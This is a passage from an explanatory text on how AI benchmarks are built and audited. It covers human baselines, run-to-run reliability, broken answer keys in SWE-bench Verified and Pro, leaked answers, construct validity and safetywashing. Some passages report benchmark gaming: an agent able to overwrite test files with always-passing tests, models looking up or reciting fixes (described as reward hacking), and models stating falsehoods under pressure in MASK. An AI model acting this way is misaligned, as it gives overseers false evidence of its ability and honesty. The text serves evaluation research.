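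The evidence supports a claim such as "these models cannot reliably write out several hundred dependent moves". It is too narrow to support "these models cannot reason", because it comes from models from the first half of 2025 and from four puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues themselves call a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. Later researchers have separated planning from execution more carefully. In *LEAD* (2026), the prompt includes the best strategy and the model writes both its move and the resulting position, so the researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the puzzle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that even very large models struggled to chain more than a few simple steps when they had to answer without written working.

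### Building a human baseline

Whether eight disks is a low limit in the Tower of Hanoi depends partly on how many people could dictate the 255 moves without a mistake. A fair comparison tests people relevant to the claim, under conditions close to the model's. Several of the researchers' choices in setting up that test can raise or lower the human score.

For a claim about professional work, the human participants should be professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluator METR, draws on attempts by people with relevant experience in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For a claim that a task is easy for most people, a broader group is better. *Do You See Me* (2025), another visual benchmark, tested seven people aged 25 to 35. Their results can show that some people manage its tasks, but are weak evidence for a claim about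 people in general. *StateSight* (2026) tested 30 adults on 60 spatial puzzles and describes them as a convenience sample. Such a sample can show whether the items make sense, but not how well the population would do.

A small group also makes the average less precise, although a larger one wouldn't correct for recruiting the wrong people. If the scores of the hospital's pharmacists have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 1.3 points with 20 pharmacists (6/√20) and 2.3 points with seven.

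Researchers can bias the result after testing by choosing whose attempts to keep. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends registering exclusion criteria in advance and testing participants' skill before the study begins. The guidelines are for trials of AI's effect on people, but both precautions also suit human baselines. METR kept only successful attempts, 286 of roughly 460, because it wanted to know how long a task takes someone who can do it. A human accuracy score calculated from those attempts would necessarily be 100%.

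People and models should get the same information, though not necessarily in the same form. In a pilot for *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people did worse than expected on a task that involved influencing what others believe. The researchers suspected that the unfamiliar interface was the cause, so they added a visual display. They also gave people a running log of their own actions, because the models could already see theirs. If they had kept the pilot figures, the models would have looked better by comparison.

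A time limit makes sense only if speed is part of the ability being measured. *StateSight* set no time limit. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), speed matters because the tasks continue to change while the player acts. Its 27 human participants could still read the instructions for as long as they liked before pressing Start. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which has people and models solve detective cases, people who took 75 minutes instead of 50 scored 0.60 higher on average, a large difference when the mean score was 1.43. The researchers could not tell whether the extra time helped or whether better players simply took longer.

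The participants in *StateSight* could zoom in on images but could not use calculators, AI systems, internet search or scratch drawings, or get help from one another. Rules this specific let a reader compare the participants with the models. METR's participants worked in the same software environment as the models. They also recorded their screens, which let reviewers catch anyone who used a forbidden AI tool.

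**Incentives.** People who earn the same whatever they answer may not try hard. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), people paid for correct answers had higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons, though the improvement was small. Many researchers still pay a flat rate. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 41 mentioned base pay but no bonus. A bonus can also reduce effort. The organisers of the detective cases paid the winner double and later suspected that players who fell behind had given up. A small payment for each correct answer avoids that problem.

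*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to report how they got people to perform well, the human scores, and any differences between the human test and the model's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that many recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

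For its test of care with prescriptions, the hospital might recruit 20 ward pharmacists from other hospitals, since its own pharmacists helped write the items. They would see the same requests as the model, do five practice items, and have an afternoon for the rest. They could use a calculator and the standard drug reference if the model had them too. If they noticed the conflicting weights on 19 of the 20 items, unclear wording would probably not explain the model's score of 6. If they noticed only 8, the designers should check the items again before attributing the model's low score to a lack of ability.

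### Humanity's First Exam

A high score can also hide a gap in ability. Kelly and colleagues planned *Humanity's First Exam* around 23 narrow skills to measure how dependably leading models answer questions that most people find easy. One item shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

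The researchers wrote 321 starting questions. Reviewers had to agree that each was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. The finished exam has 544 items, in 136 families of four closely related questions, and covers 20 of the skills.

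Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the items correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts at a family of related questions was enough. On a stricter score, which requires success across repeated runs and across related questions, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Since these models could solve something in every family, the shortfall is mainly one of consistency. It was much larger for the weakest models. One succeeded consistently on only 18.6% of the families, although it succeeded at least once in almost all of them.

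Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share partly depends on how many items contain pictures. Extra reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbols, which is better evidence of a real weakness. If a model misreads a picture, more reasoning from the wrong information may not help. *StateSight* also found that misperceived or wrongly reconstructed images were the largest category of errors.

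These figures may become outdated. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months, and invites the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

### From one try to many

A single-try score is an average over items, and different patterns of failure can produce the same average. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a model answers item *i* correctly on one try. Its expected single-try score is the mean of the *pᵢ*. If repeated tries at an item are independent given *pᵢ*, the expected share of items the model gets right on all *k* tries is the mean of *pᵢᵏ*.

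Three hypothetical models each score 97% on a single try at the hospital's items. Model X has a 97% chance of getting each item right, and its errors are independent. Model Y always gets the same 90% of the items right and has a 70% chance on each of the others, so its errors tend to fall on the same items. Model Z always fails the same 3% of items and never fails the rest.

| Tries, all of which must succeed | X: independent errors | Y: partly correlated errors | Z: fully correlated errors |
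|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 54.4% | 90.0% | 97.0% |

If an item counts as passed only when the model passes it on all k tries, the expected score for X is 0.97ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. For Y it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7ᵏ, which levels off at 90% because the model always passes 90% of the items. For Z it stays at 97% for any number of tries. A tester who ran each item only once would see no difference between the three, because the expected score for each would be 97%.

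The order reverses if one success is enough. In four tries, X would get an item right at least once more than 99.99% of the time, Y 99.9% and Z 97%. Retrying therefore works well for scattered errors but does not help with fixed ones, and it helps only if someone can recognise the right answer.

Correlation gives no such protection when the requests differ. If a nurse sends 20 requests drawn at random from the same mix as the items, each of the three models has a 0.97²⁰, or 54%, chance of answering all 20 correctly. Z has an advantage only when the same request is repeated.

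It takes many runs to distinguish a model that always gets an item right from one that usually does. A model with a 90% chance of getting an item right has a 59% chance of succeeding in all of five runs, so five successes on one item are weak evidence that a model never fails it. Averages over many items are more informative.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made such measurements on agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which summarised the work in March, reports 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark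 and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors.

For each task, the researchers calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaged the results to get a consistency score. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Two agents that each succeed in 80% of their runs can therefore score differently: one that always fails the same fifth of the tasks and passes the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five on every task scores 0.36. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

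Consistency was low for all the models. The overall reliability score also covers how well agents cope with altered conditions and whether their stated confidence matches their results. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The improvement in reliability was moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

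The study also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Some models handled the new wording well and others did not, although most handled simulated tool failures and changed data formats without much trouble. A test with a single prompt can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would with an equally reasonable wording. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness could give different results.

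The pattern of failures affects what a user can do about them. If the hospital's model always overlooks conflicting weights but handles everything else well, the hospital can send every request with two recorded weights to a pharmacist. If the same number of errors are scattered unpredictably across requests, a pharmacist has to check every reply.

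## Checking the answer key, the scoring and leaked answers

The hospital's designers have so far trusted their grader. If a model replies, "Before I work this out, which of the two weights is current?" and the grader misses the question and records a failure, the designers would report a gap that does not exist. If another reply gives a dose and remarks that weight matters for this drug, and the grader counts the remark as a question, the designers would miss a real gap.

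If a model answers a fraction *p* of items correctly, and the grader rejects a fraction *r* of the correct replies and accepts a fraction *a* of the wrong ones, the reported score is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. When *r* and *a* are both 10%, a model that answers half the items correctly scores 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. A model that answers 95% correctly scores only 86%, and about two-thirds of its recorded failures are correct replies. A grader that is good enough for weak models can therefore give misleading results for strong ones.

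### How SWE-bench scores a code change

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of software repairs, shows both kinds of error. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each problem, someone had reported a fault, called an issue, and a developer had submitted a fix with tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change to the code, or patch, has to pass two sets of tests. Those in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix. Those in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so a failure there means that the patch has broken something else.

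The developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so other correct fixes can fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a patch had to make the function display a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a later discussion that the model could not see.

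OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to find such problems. They reviewed 1,699 problems drawn at random. Three developers rated each one from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major fault. That removed 68.3% and left about 540. Reviewers had flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, with some overlap. OpenAI then kept as many as it could of the remaining problems that would take more than an hour to solve, and drew others at random to reach a set of 500, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

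GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy problems. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible problems. The reviewers had no scale for rating the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches, and could only mention it in a free-text field.

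The result mattered beyond research because OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model was becoming dangerously autonomous. Marking correct solutions as wrong makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

### The 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

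| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details that a correct fix need not have | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The issue asked for the tool's diagrams to show a certain kind of label. The developer's fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem without using that name fails before the tests can check its solution.

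A problem from sympy, a mathematics library, has a wide test. The developer had fixed three issues in a single change. The description given to the model covers only one of them, a missing solution to an equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, or 418 problems. The best model scored 80.9%, or about 404 problems, so it would have solved almost 97% of the fair ones and missed about 14.

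This ceiling assumes that the reviewers were right about all 82 problems and that the other 362, which the audit did not cover, have no such faults. Any faults among those 362 would lower the ceiling further. Applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark would put the ceiling too low, however, because OpenAI had picked out problems that a strong model struggled with. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

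The calculation fails on its third assumption, that no model passes any of the 82. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

If the top-scoring model had also passed 31 of the 82 faulty problems, only about 373 of its 404 passes would be on fair problems. It would then have solved 89% of the fair problems and left about 45 unsolved, instead of 14. A score just below the ceiling could therefore mean that a model has solved nearly all the fair problems, or that it remembers answers to the faulty ones.

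### Testing for leaked answers

To find out how widely the answers had leaked, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the problem's description, the tests and the developer's fix, and could use 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out what the other model remembered. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the problem the other model had revealed. A second judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its own questions.

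All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one problem from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

These examples prove exposure during training, but not how much it raised scores. A model that remembers a fix may also be able to work it out, and one that can't recite a fix may still have learned from it. Comparing scores on the leaked problems with scores on new ones of the same difficulty would be better evidence. When researchers did this for GSM8K, some models did markedly worse on the new questions, but many others, including leading ones, did about as well on both sets.

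On SWE-bench Verified, exposure to the answers and faulty tests made each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the description omits, a model that has seen the fix can recall the name, which programming skill alone would not reveal. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure, stopped reporting its scores, and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe had found fewer and milder cases of exposure and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

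### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* presents the benchmark as a remedy for contamination and for problems that were too simple or too similar. The day after OpenAI recommended it, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a critical audit of 100 random problems, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests were too lenient. In one problem, users had to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another test required the wrong answer "false" when checking whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, because the benchmark's makers had copied the test from code with a bug that the developers later fixed.

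The data company Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, also reviewed the scoring and found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the attempts it checked, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

OpenAI then audited the 731 public problems itself. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them. Two groups reviewed the flagged problems separately. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers judged each problem, forming their own view before reading the filter's analysis. The last two rows of the table below extend the ceiling calculation to this benchmark, where the best score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 problems.

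| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken problems | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Problems where lenient tests were the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Ceiling if no model could pass a broken problem | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken problems that the best model must have passed | 56 | 105 |

The best score is well above both ceilings, so the top model must have passed many broken problems. Lenient tests, which make a problem easier to pass, can explain only some of this. They were the main fault in about 30 problems by the first count and 69 by the second. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 or 36 problems, depending on the count, that had some other main fault, such as a test that was too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one such problem, in which the instructions asked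 for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

Some models could look up the answers instead of remembering them, because the fixes were already in the projects' histories and on the web. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index before OpenAI's audit, after finding that models copied fixes from those histories. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that 63% of one leading model's passes used fixes it had looked up. Testers can prevent this by removing the history and restricting internet access, but that doesn't affect what a model learned in training.

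OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken and has retracted its recommendation. Its two reviews covered only problems the filter had flagged, so they provide little information about faults the filter missed.

### Credit for wrong work

OpenAI chose the 138 problems for its SWE-bench Verified audit because o3 kept failing them. Choosing problems this way helps find tests that reject correct patches, but it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because models tend to pass problems with such tests.

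Researchers have found many wrong patches among those that passed benchmark tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench were wrong although they had passed. In the other, an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to write stricter tests, partly by creating wrong patches that pass the existing ones. The stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041).

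That figure may include some correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the researchers behind SWE-ABS inspected their new tests before the main experiment and found that tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on quirks of the developer's own fix. In trying to catch wrong patches, they had added more tests that were too narrow, which they had to revise or remove.

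Models have the same difficulty when they write tests. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, required a set of tests to detect the original fault, accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. The best model setup met all three requirements on 9.21% of 619 problems, although its tests passed the usual check, which is to fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference fix, on 59.29%. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block wrong patches also failed on the correct fix. Rajan also sampled 100 problems from a second version of SWE-bench Pro, for which the maintainers had repaired or retired 480 of the 731 problems in 404 hours of engineers' work. The tests for 23 of the sampled problems still accepted a patch that Rajan's checks showed to be wrong.

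*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on problems like these and applies to benchmarks in which a model acts through tools. The first part covers task validity, which means that a model can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the scorer records a success if and only if the model has completed the task. The third covers reporting, including whether the designers disclose faults they could not remove. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten.

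Several benchmarks gave credit for little or no work:

- In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The scorer checks that the booking database is the same afterwards. An agent that does nothing passes all of these, and its 38% beats the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.
- SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left its test files where the agent could overwrite them. An agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
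- KernelBench checks programs for graphics processors on random data. It varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

The checklist also catches errors that make scores too low. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites. Some of these sites changed their layout, and 13 of the 46 problems in the benchmark's browser section stopped working, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

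Designers can also apply the checklist to their own benchmarks before release. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this part by part and names the lack of a baseline from human researchers as its main gap. But a benchmark can satisfy most of the checklist and still contain wrong answers, because finding them requires someone with the right expertise to check each answer.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

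That expertise is hardest to find for difficult questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The benchmark requires numerical answers so that software can compare them with the key.

GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. The researchers consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A check after the final runs also found two questions that had not fully specified their conventions, and the answer key now accepts the conventions the agents chose. Each agent attempted the set only once, so a second run could give a slightly different score.

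Checking the questions where a strong model's answer differs from the answer key is a good way to find mistakes in the key. But if reviewers check no other questions, their corrections can only raise that model's score. If the model makes the same mistake as the expert who wrote the key, its answer counts as correct and nobody checks it.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks and find the cause of each apparent error. The physicists attributed 194 of the 308 apparent errors to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

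On the physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. Much of that rise comes from how the reviewers chose which questions to remove. They examined only questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong, and excluded 86 of the set's 202 questions as faulty. If the model had earned none of its points on those 86, removing them would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82% without regrading any answers. The removals may all be justified, but any faulty questions that the model passed are still in the set.

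CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, provides stronger evidence because experts reviewed every problem, whether or not the model had passed it. They repaired 29 problems and dropped only one, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### An audit procedure

The hospital's designers could audit their benchmark in six steps:

1. Put answers of known quality through the scorer, including the reference answer, correct answers in other words, an empty reply and a reply that lists every possibility. If the reference answer fails or the empty reply passes, the scorer needs repair.
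2. Choose what to review. Items that the best models keep failing are the quickest way to find faults, but only random samples of the failures and the passes allow an estimate of how common the errors are.
3. Have at least two qualified people judge each item before they see the key or the verdict. They should be free to decide that an item has no single right answer. Report how often they agree.
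4. Record whether each error came from the item, the key, the grader or the model. A faulty grader may need one repair, while faulty items need attention one at a time.
5. Look for leaks. Ask models to recite items from a fragment, compare their scores on old and newly written items, and read the logs for signs that a model looked up the answer.
6. Test every repair on correct answers that differ from the reference and on answers known to be wrong. Then run all the models again on the same repaired items, and publish the old and new scores with a list of the changes.

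Suppose a model passes 150 of the hospital's 200 items, for a score of 75%. Pharmacists review all 50 failures and find that 12 of the replies were correct. Correcting only these errors would raise the score to 162, or 81%. They also review 50 randomly chosen passes and find 2 wrong replies, which suggests about 6 among all 150. The corrected estimate is 150 + 12 − 6 = 156, or 78%.

The sample of passes is small, however. With 2 errors in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.5% to 14%, or 1 to 21 wrong replies among the 150. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to 81%, and the pharmacists would have to review more passes to narrow that range.

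## Testing whether the score reflects the named capability

With a repaired answer key, the hospital's designers can be fairly sure that a model deserves each pass it gets. They still don't know whether the benchmark measures how careful a model is with prescriptions. The models that do well on it may be better at everything, including arithmetic.

One way to gather evidence is to compare how different tests rank the same models. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different constructs. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis released in February 2026, Kearns uses the example of mathematics benchmarks to explain why both matter. Two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly, but if both agree just as closely with a history quiz,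 researchers have no grounds for crediting the models with a specifically mathematical ability.

### Six models and three tests

Suppose the designers run six models on their own carefulness test, another hospital's carefulness test, and the older benchmark of dosing arithmetic. Each model's rank is in brackets.

| Model | Own carefulness test | Other hospital's carefulness test | Dosing arithmetic |
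|---|---|---|---|
| P | 78% (1) | 66% (2) | 80% (4) |
| Q | 71% (2) | 70% (1) | 88% (2) |
| R | 64% (3) | 58% (3) | 72% (6) |
| S | 55% (4) | 41% (5) | 92% (1) |
| T | 49% (5) | 47% (4) | 84% (3) |
| U | 40% (6) | 35% (6) | 76% (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

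Four models' ranks differ by one place between the two carefulness tests and the other two models' ranks match, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Ranks on the designers' own test and the arithmetic benchmark differ by 3, 0, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so Σ*d*² is 32 and the correlation is 0.09. The other hospital's test also has a correlation of 0.09 with the arithmetic benchmark.

The designers hoped for this pattern. If the two figures for their own test had been reversed, they should have suspected that the test measured calculation.

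Six models are too few to establish much, though. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders would agree with the first test at least as well as the second test does, so that agreement is probably not luck. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.09 correlation with arithmetic is about −0.8 to 0.85, so a strong correlation is still possible.

The two carefulness tests may also agree for a reason unrelated to carefulness, such as using the same grader. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several constructs with each of several methods. If tests that share a method agree more than tests that share a construct, the scores reflect the method more than the construct.

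Some different constructs should correlate with each other. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a theory of which abilities are related before they can interpret the correlations. Under the theory it uses, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence.

Tests of the same subject can rank models very differently. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items on a given topic. The paper reports that models near the top on a multiple-choice test about the Hindu religion could drop almost to the bottom on text-completion items about the same subject.

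### Safety scores that follow general ability

When a benchmark is named for safety, a developer can present a better score as a safer product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far such scores merely follow general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used it as each model's capabilities score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

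| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear items | Answering from a passage that settles the question | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous items | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
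| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability and training compute. A developer could raise those scores by training a bigger model and call the result safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues named safetywashing.

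The choice of metric can produce this problem by itself. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better, so the less accurate model's score is about five times worse. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a metric that leaves out the part of the Brier score that causes this difference.

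A high correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capability undermines the claim that a higher score reflects extra work on safety. The benchmark may still be valid, because more capable models may really be better at avoiding misconceptions. In that case, researchers could leave that problem to ordinary progress and work on something else. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have one.

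Later researchers designed tests around this separation. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether pressure leads models to state falsehoods that contradict what they otherwise treat as true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so training a larger model was unlikely to raise the honesty score by itself.

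### The study of 56 benchmarks

Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general ability, but did not systematically check whether benchmarks of the same safety concept agreed. Desai, Truong and colleagues made that check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, using at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. They grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal" (declining harmful requests).

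Forty-eight benchmarks remained after the removal of four that barely separated the models and four on which formatting distorted the ranking. In bAbI, one of the four with formatting problems, the instructions called for a single-word answer, but 52 of the sampled items needed two words. On those items, 47 of the models scored zero.

Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. They had convergent validity but little discriminant validity. Safety benchmarks often lacked even convergent validity. Many pairs of benchmarks within the categories of refusal, bias and unsafe content detection had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label.

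Desai and colleagues checked these results on individual answers. For a pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers twice, first using one ability estimate per model for both benchmarks and then using a separate estimate for each. If separate estimates predict no better than a single one, the benchmarks are hard to tell apart. Separate estimates helped least within capability labels and most between refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Models that score well on refusal tend to score badly on over-refusal, so these two labels describe distinct behaviour.

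The relabelling test checks whether a benchmark has the wrong label. The researchers calculated the benchmark's average correlation with the benchmarks under a rival label, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other benchmarks under its own label. A positive result favours the rival label. In the invented table, the test of "carefulness" against "arithmetic" gives 0.09 − 0.89 = −0.80, so the hospital can keep its label.

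| Benchmark | Own label | Rival label | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | Reasoning, knowledge, comprehension | −0.62 to −0.52, all intervals below zero |

The items help explain the two failures. A BBQ item might mention that a man and a woman both go to the gym and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but an unbiased model that reasons badly may also pick him. The BBQ-accuracy score also averages ambiguous and clear items. In *Safetywashing*, only scores on the clear items rose with capability, so the averaging may be part of the explanation. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial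 model releases.

In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 from a description that includes race and gender, and they score lower if their rate of "yes" answers differs between groups. A model whose predictions reflect real inequality more accurately may therefore score worse. The evidence for relabelling the benchmark is weaker than the interval suggests, because the researchers chose the rival label after seeing the correlations. Their hypothesis about BBQ, by contrast, came from earlier work.

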